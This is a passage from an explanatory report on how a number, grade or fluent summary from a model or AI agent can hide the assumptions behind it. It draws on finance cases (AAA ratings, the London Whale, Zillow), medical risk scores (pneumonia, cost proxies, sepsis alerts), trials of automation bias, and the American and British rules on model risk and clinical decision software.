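Checking in this order can miss an error that looks fine in the explanation, because nothing prompts the analyst to open the data. Gu and colleagues illustrate this with an invented online shop. An analyst wants to know how many different products bought in November were later returned, but asks the assistant for the number of "items". The assistant answers five. The analyst reads the explanation, skims the code and accepts the answer. However, the assistant has counted units, and only two different products were returned.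 An intermediate table would have shown this. The study was qualitative, so it describes how people check results but doesn't measure how often they miss errors.

However, tables would not have revealed the agent's leanings in the farm trial. A table of yields per hectare is correct, but neither it nor the code nor the prose shows what the answer would have been per unit of cost. To find that out, the analyst has to think of using that measure.

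Earlier research cited in *How Do Data Analysts Respond to AI Assistance?* (Gu, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2024) found that analysts were often unaware of the alternatives open to them. In the 2024 study, 13 analysts worked on the football red-card data while a hidden experimenter sent suggestions, such as considering players' ages. The analysts mainly wanted to finish quickly, whereas the suggestions were meant to make the work more thorough. An agent that offers one sensible option and the code to run it suits an analyst in a hurry very well.

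Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* describes interviews with 17 researchers and suggests that they may need to know whether an agent followed the requested method, which sources it left out and what information it accessed. These checks are sensible, but they leave a similar gap, because the first does not help someone who never requested a particular method.

### When many organisations use the same model

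In the trial, the agent's preferences were assigned by coin flip and so were evenly spread, but a commercial agent has whatever preferences its training gave it. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. The Claude Code usage data came from about 235,000 people, so a default like this could affect many analyses.

Suppose ten hospitals evaluate similar phone programmes with the same agent, and their analysts follow its default 86% of the time on choices where they would otherwise be evenly and independently split. Two analysts would then agree on a given choice 76% of the time instead of 50%, and on all four choices 33% of the time instead of 6%, even though they would have no more evidence.

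A standard formula for correlated observations shows how little the extra hospitals add:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of evaluations and ρ is the correlation between any two analysts' choices. If either option was equally likely to be the model's default, ρ is (0.86 − 0.14)², or about 0.52. In terms of independent judgment on each choice, ten evaluations are then equivalent to about 1.8 separate ones, and even a thousand are equivalent to fewer than two. The hospitals would still have independent patients, so pooling their results would reduce sampling error but not any shift caused by the shared choice.

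These figures probably overstate the change, because analysts who trained on the same textbooks also share habits. Agents don't always narrow the range of methods, either. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each on the immigration question that 73 human teams had studied. Codex tried about as many statistical models per run as a sample of the human teams did, and Claude Code tried about three times as many. Both agents' estimates were broadly in line with the human teams' estimates.

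But the agents did share some habits. On a combined measure of support for social policy, both departed from the human teams in the same direction, and Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that both built the measure from a more uniform set of questions. An agent that tries fifty models in a run may also still favour the same one each time it has to recommend a single answer. The strength of such a default may depend on the task, and an organisation can check it by running the same request repeatedly.

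*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that in eighteen months the best automated reviewers went from detecting about 30% of the errors in policy evaluations to detecting 99%. But even a reviewer that detected every error would have no reason to flag a shared default such as yield per hectare, because choosing that measure isn't an error.

Herdağdelen and colleagues worry that such defaults could determine decisions in science and policy, including in research on AI safety. A hospital reviewer should therefore ask which options the analyst rejected and whether the recommendation would still hold under them. Those options might come up earlier if the analyst gives a view before seeing the agent's, or if the agent argues both sides. The reviewer can also have the agent rerun the analysis with those options. With two options for each of the four choices in the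 farm study, there are only 16 combinations to try.

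## Finance: risk reduced to a number or a grade, and the rules that followed

Banks and investors acted on one-number summaries of complicated models long before anyone could question a model in plain language. The best-documented failures date from 2008, 2012 and 2021. None of them involved a language model, so they aren't evidence about chatbots, but they show what can happen when people see a number or a grade instead of a model's assumptions. In the first two cases, investigators obtained internal emails and documents that show who knew about an assumption and why it never reached the people making the decision.

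### The triple-A grade

Before 2008, investment banks bought mortgages by the thousand, pooled them and sold slices of the income. Losses hit the bottom slice first and reached the top slice only after wiping out those below it. Bankers also bundled slices from many pools into new securities called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and sliced those in turn. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) graded each slice, and the top one usually got AAA, the highest grade.

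The safety of a top slice depends heavily on whether defaults come together. A thousand loans make 499,500 pairs, and nobody had the data to estimate a correlation for each. David Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, offered a way round this with a copula, a function that combines the default risks of single loans into the probability of any combination of defaults. In its simplest form, the one-factor Gaussian copula, each loan gets a score:

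Xᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

M is a factor that all borrowers share, such as the state of the housing market, and Zᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Both follow the standard bell curve. A borrower defaults if the score falls below a cut-off, which the analyst sets to give the right overall default rate, p. All the information about how defaults cluster is in the single parameter ρ. At zero, borrowers default independently, and at one, they all default or none do. For a very large pool of equal loans, the chance that more than a share x of them default is:

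P(share > x) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(x)) / √ρ)

Φ gives the probability that a draw from the bell curve falls below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. Suppose an invented slice loses money only if more than 20% of the loans default:

| Default rate, p | Correlation, ρ | Chance that the slice loses money |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.01% (1 in 8,800) |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.4% (1 in 270) |
| 5% | 0.20 | 2.3% (1 in 43) |
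| 5% | 0.30 | 4.3% (1 in 23) |
| 10% | 0.05 | 2.0% (1 in 51) |

The expected number of defaults is the same in the first four rows, but the slice is almost 400 times as likely to lose money in the fourth row as in the first. A buyer who saw only "AAA" couldn't tell which row the agency had used, or how far the grade would fall if that choice was wrong. The agencies' own tools used several correlation values for different kinds of asset, but this didn't make the grade any more informative.

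The grades depended on the hidden assumption that defaults would cluster no more than they had in decades without a nationwide fall in American house prices. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that Moody's rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities AAA from 2000 to 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had rated AAA in 2006.

The agencies' analysts knew about the correlation assumption, and so did the bankers, who designed deals to pass the agencies' tests. Li told the Wall Street Journal in 2005 that the most dangerous part "is when people believe everything coming out of it." A determined buyer could have read the published methods, but many buyers had little reason to, because investment mandates and bank capital rules referred only to the letter grade.

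The formula was only partly to blame. The agencies also got default rates badly wrong, and as the last row of the table shows, doubling the default rate does about as much damage as raising the correlation from 0.05 to 0.20. For *The formula that killed Wall Street* (2014), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears interviewed specialists who worked with copulas at banks and found that they were well aware of the flaws. They kept using the model partly because everyone else did, which made it a convenient way to quote prices and agree on profits.

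Another explanation is incentives. The seller of a security paid for its rating and could take the business to another agency. At least one S&P employee was not misled by the grades, and hoped in a 2006 internal email that colleagues would be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". Buyers also had a hint of the risk, since AAA slices of CDOs paid more interest than AAA company bonds. Some buyers probably took the extra income without asking why it was higher.

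In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress tried to restore some of the information that ratings leave out. The act requires credit rating agencies to publish a form with each rating that names the five assumptions that would affect it most if they proved wrong, and gives examples of how much each one matters. Congress also told regulators to remove references to ratings from their own rules, so that fewer decisions would depend on the letter grade alone.

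### JPMorgan and the London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's surplus deposits. Early in 2012, its traders built up enormous positions in credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the chance that companies will default. Competitors called one trader the London Whale because of the size of the trades. The office lost at least $6.2 billion. A task force of the bank's managers reported on the losses in January 2013. Two months later, a US Senate subcommittee published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a report of about 300 pages.

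Managers watched the office's risk partly through value-at-risk (VaR). The bank's version was the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 5% of trading days, or about one day a month. VaR doesn't measure how bad that day could be. A portfolio with a VaR of $66 million might lose $70 million or $2 billion on its worst day. VaR also covers only one day, which matters little for a small holding but a great deal for one too big to sell quickly without moving the market.

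In January 2012, the office's VaR rose above its limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit. The bank raised the limit temporarily, and at the end of the month it moved the office to a new VaR model. The reported figure dropped from $132 million to $66 million. The traders kept buying, and the face value of their positions grew from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion by the end of March.

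The new model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. One step measured how much certain rates had moved, but it divided each change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. For a rate that rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10 / 210, or 4.8%, instead of 10 / 105, or 9.5%. The task force concluded that this error probably halved the measured volatility and so lowered the VaR. The new model differed from the old one in other ways, so the error may not account for the entire drop.

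Plenty of people could have noticed that something was wrong:

- The modeller had never built a VaR model before and had little support.
- The bank's model reviewers knew that people were filling in the spreadsheets by hand. They approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate it, and didn't make sure that it had.
- Senior managers knew that a new model was about to reduce the figure just after the office had broken its limit.
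- The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's federal supervisor, received notice of the breach and of the new model, but asked no questions at the time.

Other measures clearly showed the danger. The office breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year. At the start of March, one measure put the possible loss over a year at $6.3 billion, very close to the final loss, but a risk manager in the office thought the number was garbage.

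This makes it hard to argue that VaR misled the bank. People had several numbers and gave weight to the one that allowed them to continue. Many in the office thought the old model overstated the risk, which was a respectable reason for wanting a new one. The Senate investigators also found that traders hid losses by valuing their positions too favourably, which no risk model would have corrected. The spreadsheet error probably mattered most to people further away, including shareholders, who saw a figure comfortably below its limit. In April the bank told shareholders that the office's average VaR for the quarter had been $67 million. In May, after returning to the old model, it changed the figure to $129 million.

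### Zillow's offers for houses

In 2018 Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes from their owners, repairing them and reselling them. To set its offers, it had to forecast what each house would sell for three to six months later, which is a different quantity from the house's current value. In the third quarter of 2021 the company bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. In November it closed the home-buying business, wrote down the value of the homes it held by $304 million and announced that it would cut about a quarter of its staff. The chief executive, Rich Barton, explained that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

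The most obvious assumption hidden in Zillow's forecasts was that house prices would keep behaving as they had in the recent past. Early in 2021 prices rose faster than Zillow had forecast, so it made more on each house than it expected. Growth then slowed, but the company was still buying at prices that suited the boom. Its forecasts were based on a market unlike the one it was now buying in, and it owned thousands of houses by the time it saw the results.

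A less obvious assumption is that owners are as likely to accept an offer that is too low as one that is too high. Suppose a company offers $285,000, $300,000 and $315,000 for three houses that will each sell for $300,000. The offers are right on average, but if the owners know what their houses are worth, the first refuses and the other two accept, so the company overpays by an average of $7,500 on the houses it buys. A model that looks unbiased on all houses can therefore lose money on the ones people agree to sell, especially since owners know about defects that its data may leave out, such as damp in the basement.

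Zillow's forecasters and executives knew that forecasts could miss, and the company had warned investors of this. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that managers had been raising offers to buy more houses and catch up with a competitor. Shareholders later made similar allegations in court. If this is right, the company did not act on the uncertainty because it wanted to buy more houses, and it might have adjusted a more careful forecast upwards too.

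This case is much less well documented than the other two because the evidence comes from company statements, journalism and a lawsuit rather than an official investigation. It's also unclear how much Zillow's model was to blame. Opendoor, Zillow's largest competitor, stayed in the business and had to write down the value of its houses by $573 million in one quarter of 2022, after mortgage rates rose. Buying houses with borrowed money to resell months later may be risky however good the forecast is.

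### Language models in finance so far

No failure of a language-model front end in finance seems to have a public record as detailed as these. Banks seldom publish their mistakes, so this isn't strong evidence that front ends are safe. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a June meeting of people from banks, technology companies and other organisations, who gave personal views, not the Bank's. One suggestion was more standardised reporting of AI incidents, so that firms could learn from each other's failures. The minutes describe no case of a front end misleading a decision-maker.

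Some failures might also go unnoticed for a long time. One of the consortium's working groups distinguished fast problems, such as an outage at an AI provider, from errors that spread gradually across firms and are noticed only when someone compares them. Shared defaults in AI agents could go unnoticed in the same way. Members also warned that AI could quickly produce large amounts of research and analysis, some of it flawed, and that this could affect decisions.

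The *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) gave language-model agents 537 questions of the kind a junior financial analyst handles, and the best model, OpenAI's o3, answered 46.8% correctly. Models have since improved so much that this figure is mainly of historical interest. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), researchers asked language models to assess loan applications that differed only in details such as race and credit score. Black applicants needed a credit score about 120 points higher than white applicants to be approved as often. Telling the models to avoid bias removed most of the gap.

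The mortgage experiment had no underlying credit model, so the language model made the judgement itself. A loan officer who read one of its well-written refusals could not have seen the pattern, which appeared only across thousands of applications. Neither test measured whether people would have caught the errors.

### Effective challenge

American bank supervisors had already written rules for model failures when the London Whale losses occurred. The Federal Reserve and the OCC jointly issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, nine months before JPMorgan changed its VaR model. The guidance covers both models that are wrong and sound models that people misuse or misunderstand.

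Its main principle is effective challenge, which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get changes made. They need incentives, competence and influence. The JPMorgan case shows why technical skill alone isn't enough. The bank's reviewers could identify a weakness in the spreadsheets, but the office still got its model approved before fixing the weakness. Reviewers need the power to refuse approval, or at least to withdraw it when the promised work doesn't happen.

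The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator, adopted its own version in 2017. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) explains why banks can't leave the checking to the people who use a model. Users concentrate on whatever affects their own results or pay, and are less likely to question an outcome that benefits them. A trader whose measured risk has just halved is one example. The hospital manager who wants the phone programme to succeed is in a similar position, but has no in-house reviewer.

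The FDIC text also recommends that reports show estimates under several assumptions, because modellers and decision-makers often have different backgrounds and may read the same report differently. A range can signal uncertainty and avoid what the guidance calls "spurious precision". The three agencies replaced this whole framework in April 2026.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge, now defined by expertise, independence and organisational standing, but is otherwise less demanding. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The definition of a model now covers only "complex" quantitative methods and excludes simple arithmetic, such as that in spreadsheets. JPMorgan's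 faulty division was simple arithmetic in a spreadsheet, but it was part of a statistical model that the new definition would still cover.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are new and changing fast. Banks are still supposed to choose suitable controls for these tools under their general risk management, so the tools are not exempt from all expectations, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. The agencies also planned to ask for public comment on how banks use such AI.

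The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), which announced a framework for examiners who assess banks' use of AI. The agency now calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order. The framework has sixteen components, including testing and vendor risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new requirements for banks, and model risk principles "may be instructive" for AI.

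Under the OCC framework, a system's risk rating may depend on the consequences of failure, how much authority the system has and how closely people oversee it, regardless of its technical sophistication. This is sensible, since simple tools such as JPMorgan's spreadsheets can also fail with serious consequences. The framework suggests that a simple agent that can initiate payments could be riskier than an advanced model limited to "internal drafting assistance". That is often true, but a language model that drafts the risk summary for a bank's board could still influence a very large decision, so a bank shouldn't put it in the lowest category just because it only writes.

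### The British rules

The British equivalent is *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect in May 2024 and applies to firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Its five principles cover identifying models, governance, development, independent validation and what to do when a model performs poorly.

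SS1/23 is more specific than the American guidance about extrapolation. Under it, firms should record each model's operating boundaries, meaning the range of data used to fit it, and assume that using the model outside them carries more risk. Boards should understand the boundaries of the most important models and challenge their results. If someone adjusts a model's output by judgement, the report should show the result with and without the adjustment. That last rule would have been useful at Zillow, where managers were adding to the company's offers for houses, but Zillow was not a bank and neither country's guidance covered it.

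The PRA extended the principles to stress-testing models in an April 2026 amendment, as Lagan describes in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*. The Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025) records two meetings with 21 firms on how to apply the principles to AI.

### Is the language layer part of the model?

Suppose a bank has validated a credit-risk model, and then adds a front end that answers managers' questions about its results. Whether anyone has to validate the front end depends on which rules apply:

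| | US guidance, 2011 | US guidance, 2026 | SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's output | Quantitative | Quantitative | Quantitative or qualitative |
| Reports | Subject to validation | Not in the definition of a model | Subject to review and verification |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded | Covered if it fits the definition |

The old American guidance would probably have treated a plain-language front end as part of the model. The FDIC version divided a model into input, processing and reporting components, and described the last as the part that "translates the estimates into useful business information", which is what a plain-language front end does. The 2026 guidance drops this description and excludes generative AI, so it covers a credit model but not the generative AI layer that explains it. Many front ends could now fall outside the only American guidance that told banks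 to validate reports.

SS1/23, by contrast, asks firms to verify that reports based on a model are "accurate, complete, informative, and appropriately designed for their intended use". A summary that leaves out the margin of error would probably not count as complete. In the June minutes, consortium members favoured managing risk across the whole AI system, including prompts and the software that retrieves documents for the language model. They also wanted the individual parts tested, because a supplier can update one model without the rest changing.

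There are reasonable arguments against treating every front end as a model. Wording doesn't alter the number, and banks have never validated each analyst's covering email. The consortium's members also noted that firms often rate generative AI as high risk under SS1/23, which makes it harder to keep the controls proportionate. Overly strict rules could leave managers with an unexplained number, which isn't obviously safer. Still, an analyst writes one email at a time, while a front end that tends to drop caveats will do so in every answer. The bank can also test the front end in advance by giving it results with known limitations and checking whether its text mentions them.

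The case for validation is much stronger if the front end also chooses the analysis, because the bank's approval of some other model is then no reason to trust the result. Even the lenient 2026 guidance assumes that validation generally happens before a model's first use. But an agent that writes a new regression for each question produces models that a manager may use once, within a minute, and never again. No validation team could review them all, so the bank would have to approve a limited set of methods for the agent, much as Netflix did with its tool, or send any answer that matters to a person with the time and authority to challenge it. Consortium members doubted that human review is practical everywhere, which makes the choice of approved methods more important.

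## Medicine: risk scores, clinical advice and the rules on them

Hospitals also act on single numbers called risk scores, which estimate how likely a patient is to die, fall seriously ill or be readmitted. Staff use them to decide who gets a bed or extra care. Three well-documented scores each depended on a hidden assumption, and none involved a language model. Researchers stopped one before it was used on any patients, but the other two were already in wide use when outsiders found the fault.

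### Asthma patients who looked safe

In the mid-1990s, an American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler standard method. The team still kept them out of the planned clinical trial, for reasons Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

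Another, less accurate method produced readable rules, including one that linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that used the model to send them home would have removed the care that kept their death rate low. The child-welfare records had the same problem, since past decisions had changed the outcomes there too.

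The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern as well. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without asthma patients. But they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns nobody knew about, for instance that pregnancy lowers the risk.

No clinician ever saw the networks' scores, but a newer model from the 2015 paper shows why a score alone wouldn't have revealed the fault. It adds up a contribution from each variable, and from some pairs of variables, then converts the total into a probability:

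score = baseline + sum of contributions

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

About 10.9% of the 14,199 patients in the data died, which corresponds to a score of −2.1. Suppose the model subtracts 0.3 for asthma in an otherwise average patient. The screen would show a risk of 8%. If asthma really adds 0.3 for a patient who doesn't get intensive care, the right figure is 14%, but both figures look plausible. A list of the main reasons for concern wouldn't reveal the error, because it would leave out asthma. The doctor would need to see asthma listed as a reason for the low score.

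Caruana and colleagues drew each contribution as a graph, so that doctors could inspect the model and delete or redraw the parts that looked wrong. The graphs again showed asthma appearing to lower the risk. They also showed the same pattern for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s team had missed. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a 2017 talk by Caruana, the older method had not produced a rule about chest pain. The 1990s team had therefore caught the asthma pattern partly by luck.

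The graphs also exposed a gap in the data. The records listed a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, which meant that staff had either not measured it or assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the model had no data for most ordinary heart rates.

In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana points out that the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they usually get, but not for a doctor deciding whether to give that care.

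In the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues also describe a readmission model built from the records of 195,901 patients. It gave one patient a 93% chance of returning within 30 days, mainly because of 40 earlier hospital visits, 19 of them in the past year. Large doses of amoxicillin, an antibiotic, also raised the score. The researchers stress that the model is not causal, and suggest that the doses were a sign of an infection that wasn't responding to treatment. If a manager asked a front end why this patient was likely to come back, "because of amoxicillin" would describe the model accurately but would be bad medical advice.

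### Cost in place of illness

American health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs, and use commercial software to decide who should get it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

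The software predicted how much a patient would cost, not how ill the patient was. Cost is a convenient proxy for illness because sick people usually cost more and every insurer has billing data. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. The scores matched actual costs about equally well for both groups, so anyone who checked them only against costs would have found little wrong.

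Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients automatically selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

Doctors had some chance to notice the bias. When a patient's score was fairly high but below the automatic cut-off, the system gave the doctor background information and prompted them to consider whether the patient would benefit from the programme. The doctor could see that this patient was sicker than the score suggested, but not that the same was true of thousands of others. Obermeyer and colleagues found that doctors' choices corrected only a small part of the bias.

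This was the easiest of the three faults to put into words. A note on the screen that the score predicted spending would at least have given doctors a reason to doubt it. The researchers worked with the manufacturer to try a version that predicted health as well as cost, and it reduced the bias by 84%.

### A sepsis alert in new hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that gave every hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updated it every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. These are the results for alerts at a score of 6 or more, partly worked out from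 the published totals:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, but raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis, and many of those were already getting treatment. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients with an alert. Its AUC was 0.63, well below the figure Epic had reported.

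Part of the disagreement was about what the model should predict. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers called that definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the score may partly have reflected what doctors already suspected.

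Nurses and doctors saw a score and an alert, but not the definition of sepsis or how the model performed at their hospital. They could notice false alarms, but missed cases, the more dangerous error, were harder to see because they looked like any other patient without an alert. Results elsewhere also varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites validations with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

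Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a stricter clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four American health systems. It outperformed the first version at all four, though the results still differed between them:

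| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

A score of 20 would be above the cut-off in Michigan and below it everywhere else, so a front end that described 20 as "low risk" would contradict the cut-off in Michigan. The last row covers patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using these patients' scores, so they had no reliable warning from the model.

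Most alerts are still false, mainly because sepsis is rare. In Michigan, 4.1% of the patients in the test had sepsis. The model caught 60% of them and wrongly flagged 17% of the others, so the chance that a flagged patient had sepsis was:

(0.6 × 0.041) / (0.6 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 0.13

Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the results may not apply to hospitals that skip this step. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

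### Doctors and patients who ask a language model

A risk score gives a doctor only a number, but a language model can also give reasons for a diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested how doctors are affected when those reasons are wrong. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases.

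Doctors who got the flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, bad advice lowered scores by about 28 points on each. Training had not fully protected these doctors. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether a model that is wrong half the time is worse than none. In a separate trial by the same researchers, doctors with GPT-4o scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for doctors with only conventional resources, so good advice can help a great deal.

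American trials found smaller benefits. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 92 doctors cases on managing patients' care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and spent longer on each case. In the team's earlier trial on diagnosis, GPT-4 made no significant difference to doctors' scores (76% with it and 74% without), although the model scored much higher alone.

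The largest study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared 39,849 visits to 15 ordinary clinics in Nairobi. Some of the clinicians had an assistant built on GPT-4o, which read their notes in the background and interrupted only for serious concerns. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. How patients said they felt afterwards did not differ significantly between the two groups. The study is real evidence of benefit, although OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, took part in it, and the reviewers judged written records, not patients' health. The clinicians also reached their own view before the assistant commented, whereas Qazi's doctors had an assistant's advice in front of them as they worked.

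The public had less success. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who could use any source they liked.

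| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. They often left out important details and didn't always take up the model's correct suggestions. When two people described similar symptoms of a bleed on the brain, the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The team also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results did not predict how people would fare, which is a good reason not to treat tests with simulated users as evidence about people. All three chatbots are now old. Newer ones may ask better follow-up questions, but higher exam scores wouldn't show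 this.

None of these trials tested a language model that explained a risk score, as a plain-language interface in a hospital would. The closest evidence is from a study of image-based explanations. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 clinicians to work out why patients were struggling to breathe. Without AI, they made the right diagnosis 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model, which for example rated anyone aged 80 or over as likely to have pneumonia, lowered this by 11.3 points. The drop was 9.1 points among clinicians who also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, a visible sign of the bias, but showing them made no significant difference to accuracy.

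### The American exemption for reviewable software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless an exemption applies. Congress created one in 2016 for some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

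- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

For the last condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of how the developer built and tested the software, including the data used and the results of any clinical studies. The description should let doctors judge whether the data represent their own patients. The software should also point out anything missing or unexpected in the current patient's information. These recommendations are not binding, and developers may meet the condition in other ways.

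Tools for urgent decisions don't qualify, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to check. The FDA cites automation bias as a reason. A tool that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours is therefore a device, and a sepsis alert presumably is too. A tool that predicts heart trouble over a longer period may escape enforcement. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical.

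The 2026 guidance is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. Software previously had to offer a list of options, as the law firm Hooper Lundy points out. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce its rules against software that offers only one, if only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. One of the guidance's examples, which is close to a plain-language front end, is software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary, including a specific diagnosis, for a doctor to review and finalise. The same software would remain a device if it analysed the image itself, or based the diagnosis on information that nobody could trace to accepted sources. The last restriction could exclude a language model that answers from its own general knowledge.

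### Does a fluent summary meet the test?

A fluent summary such as "This patient is at low risk because of a normal temperature and a good blood test" gives reasons but omits where the model came from and how well it works. A front end could add this information in plain language, and would then probably satisfy the FDA's recommendations.

The doctor still might not be able to judge the result. Suppose a front end had shown, alongside the pneumonia score, an accurate note that the developers trained the model on 9,847 patients, tested it on 4,352 others and found it more accurate than older methods. A doctor could confirm that those patients resembled the hospital's own and still not know that intensive care had made asthma look harmless. A similar description of the health-cost software would have been more useful, as long as it named the quantity the software predicted. For the first Epic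 model, a summary of the developer's own tests would have been reassuring but wrong about how well the model worked in Michigan.

Explanations that a language model writes for each patient are also harder to check than a product label. A developer can write a label once and have experts check it, but a language model may describe the same underlying model differently every time. The FDA wants doctors to understand how the logic applied to their patient, so an unfaithful explanation should fail the FDA's test however well it reads.

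The legal condition concerns what the developer intends the software to do, and the agency notes only that developers may "in some cases" need to test usability. A stronger check would be to give doctors some wrong recommendations, as Qazi and colleagues did, and count how many they reject. Passing this test would show that doctors can review the software's advice independently.

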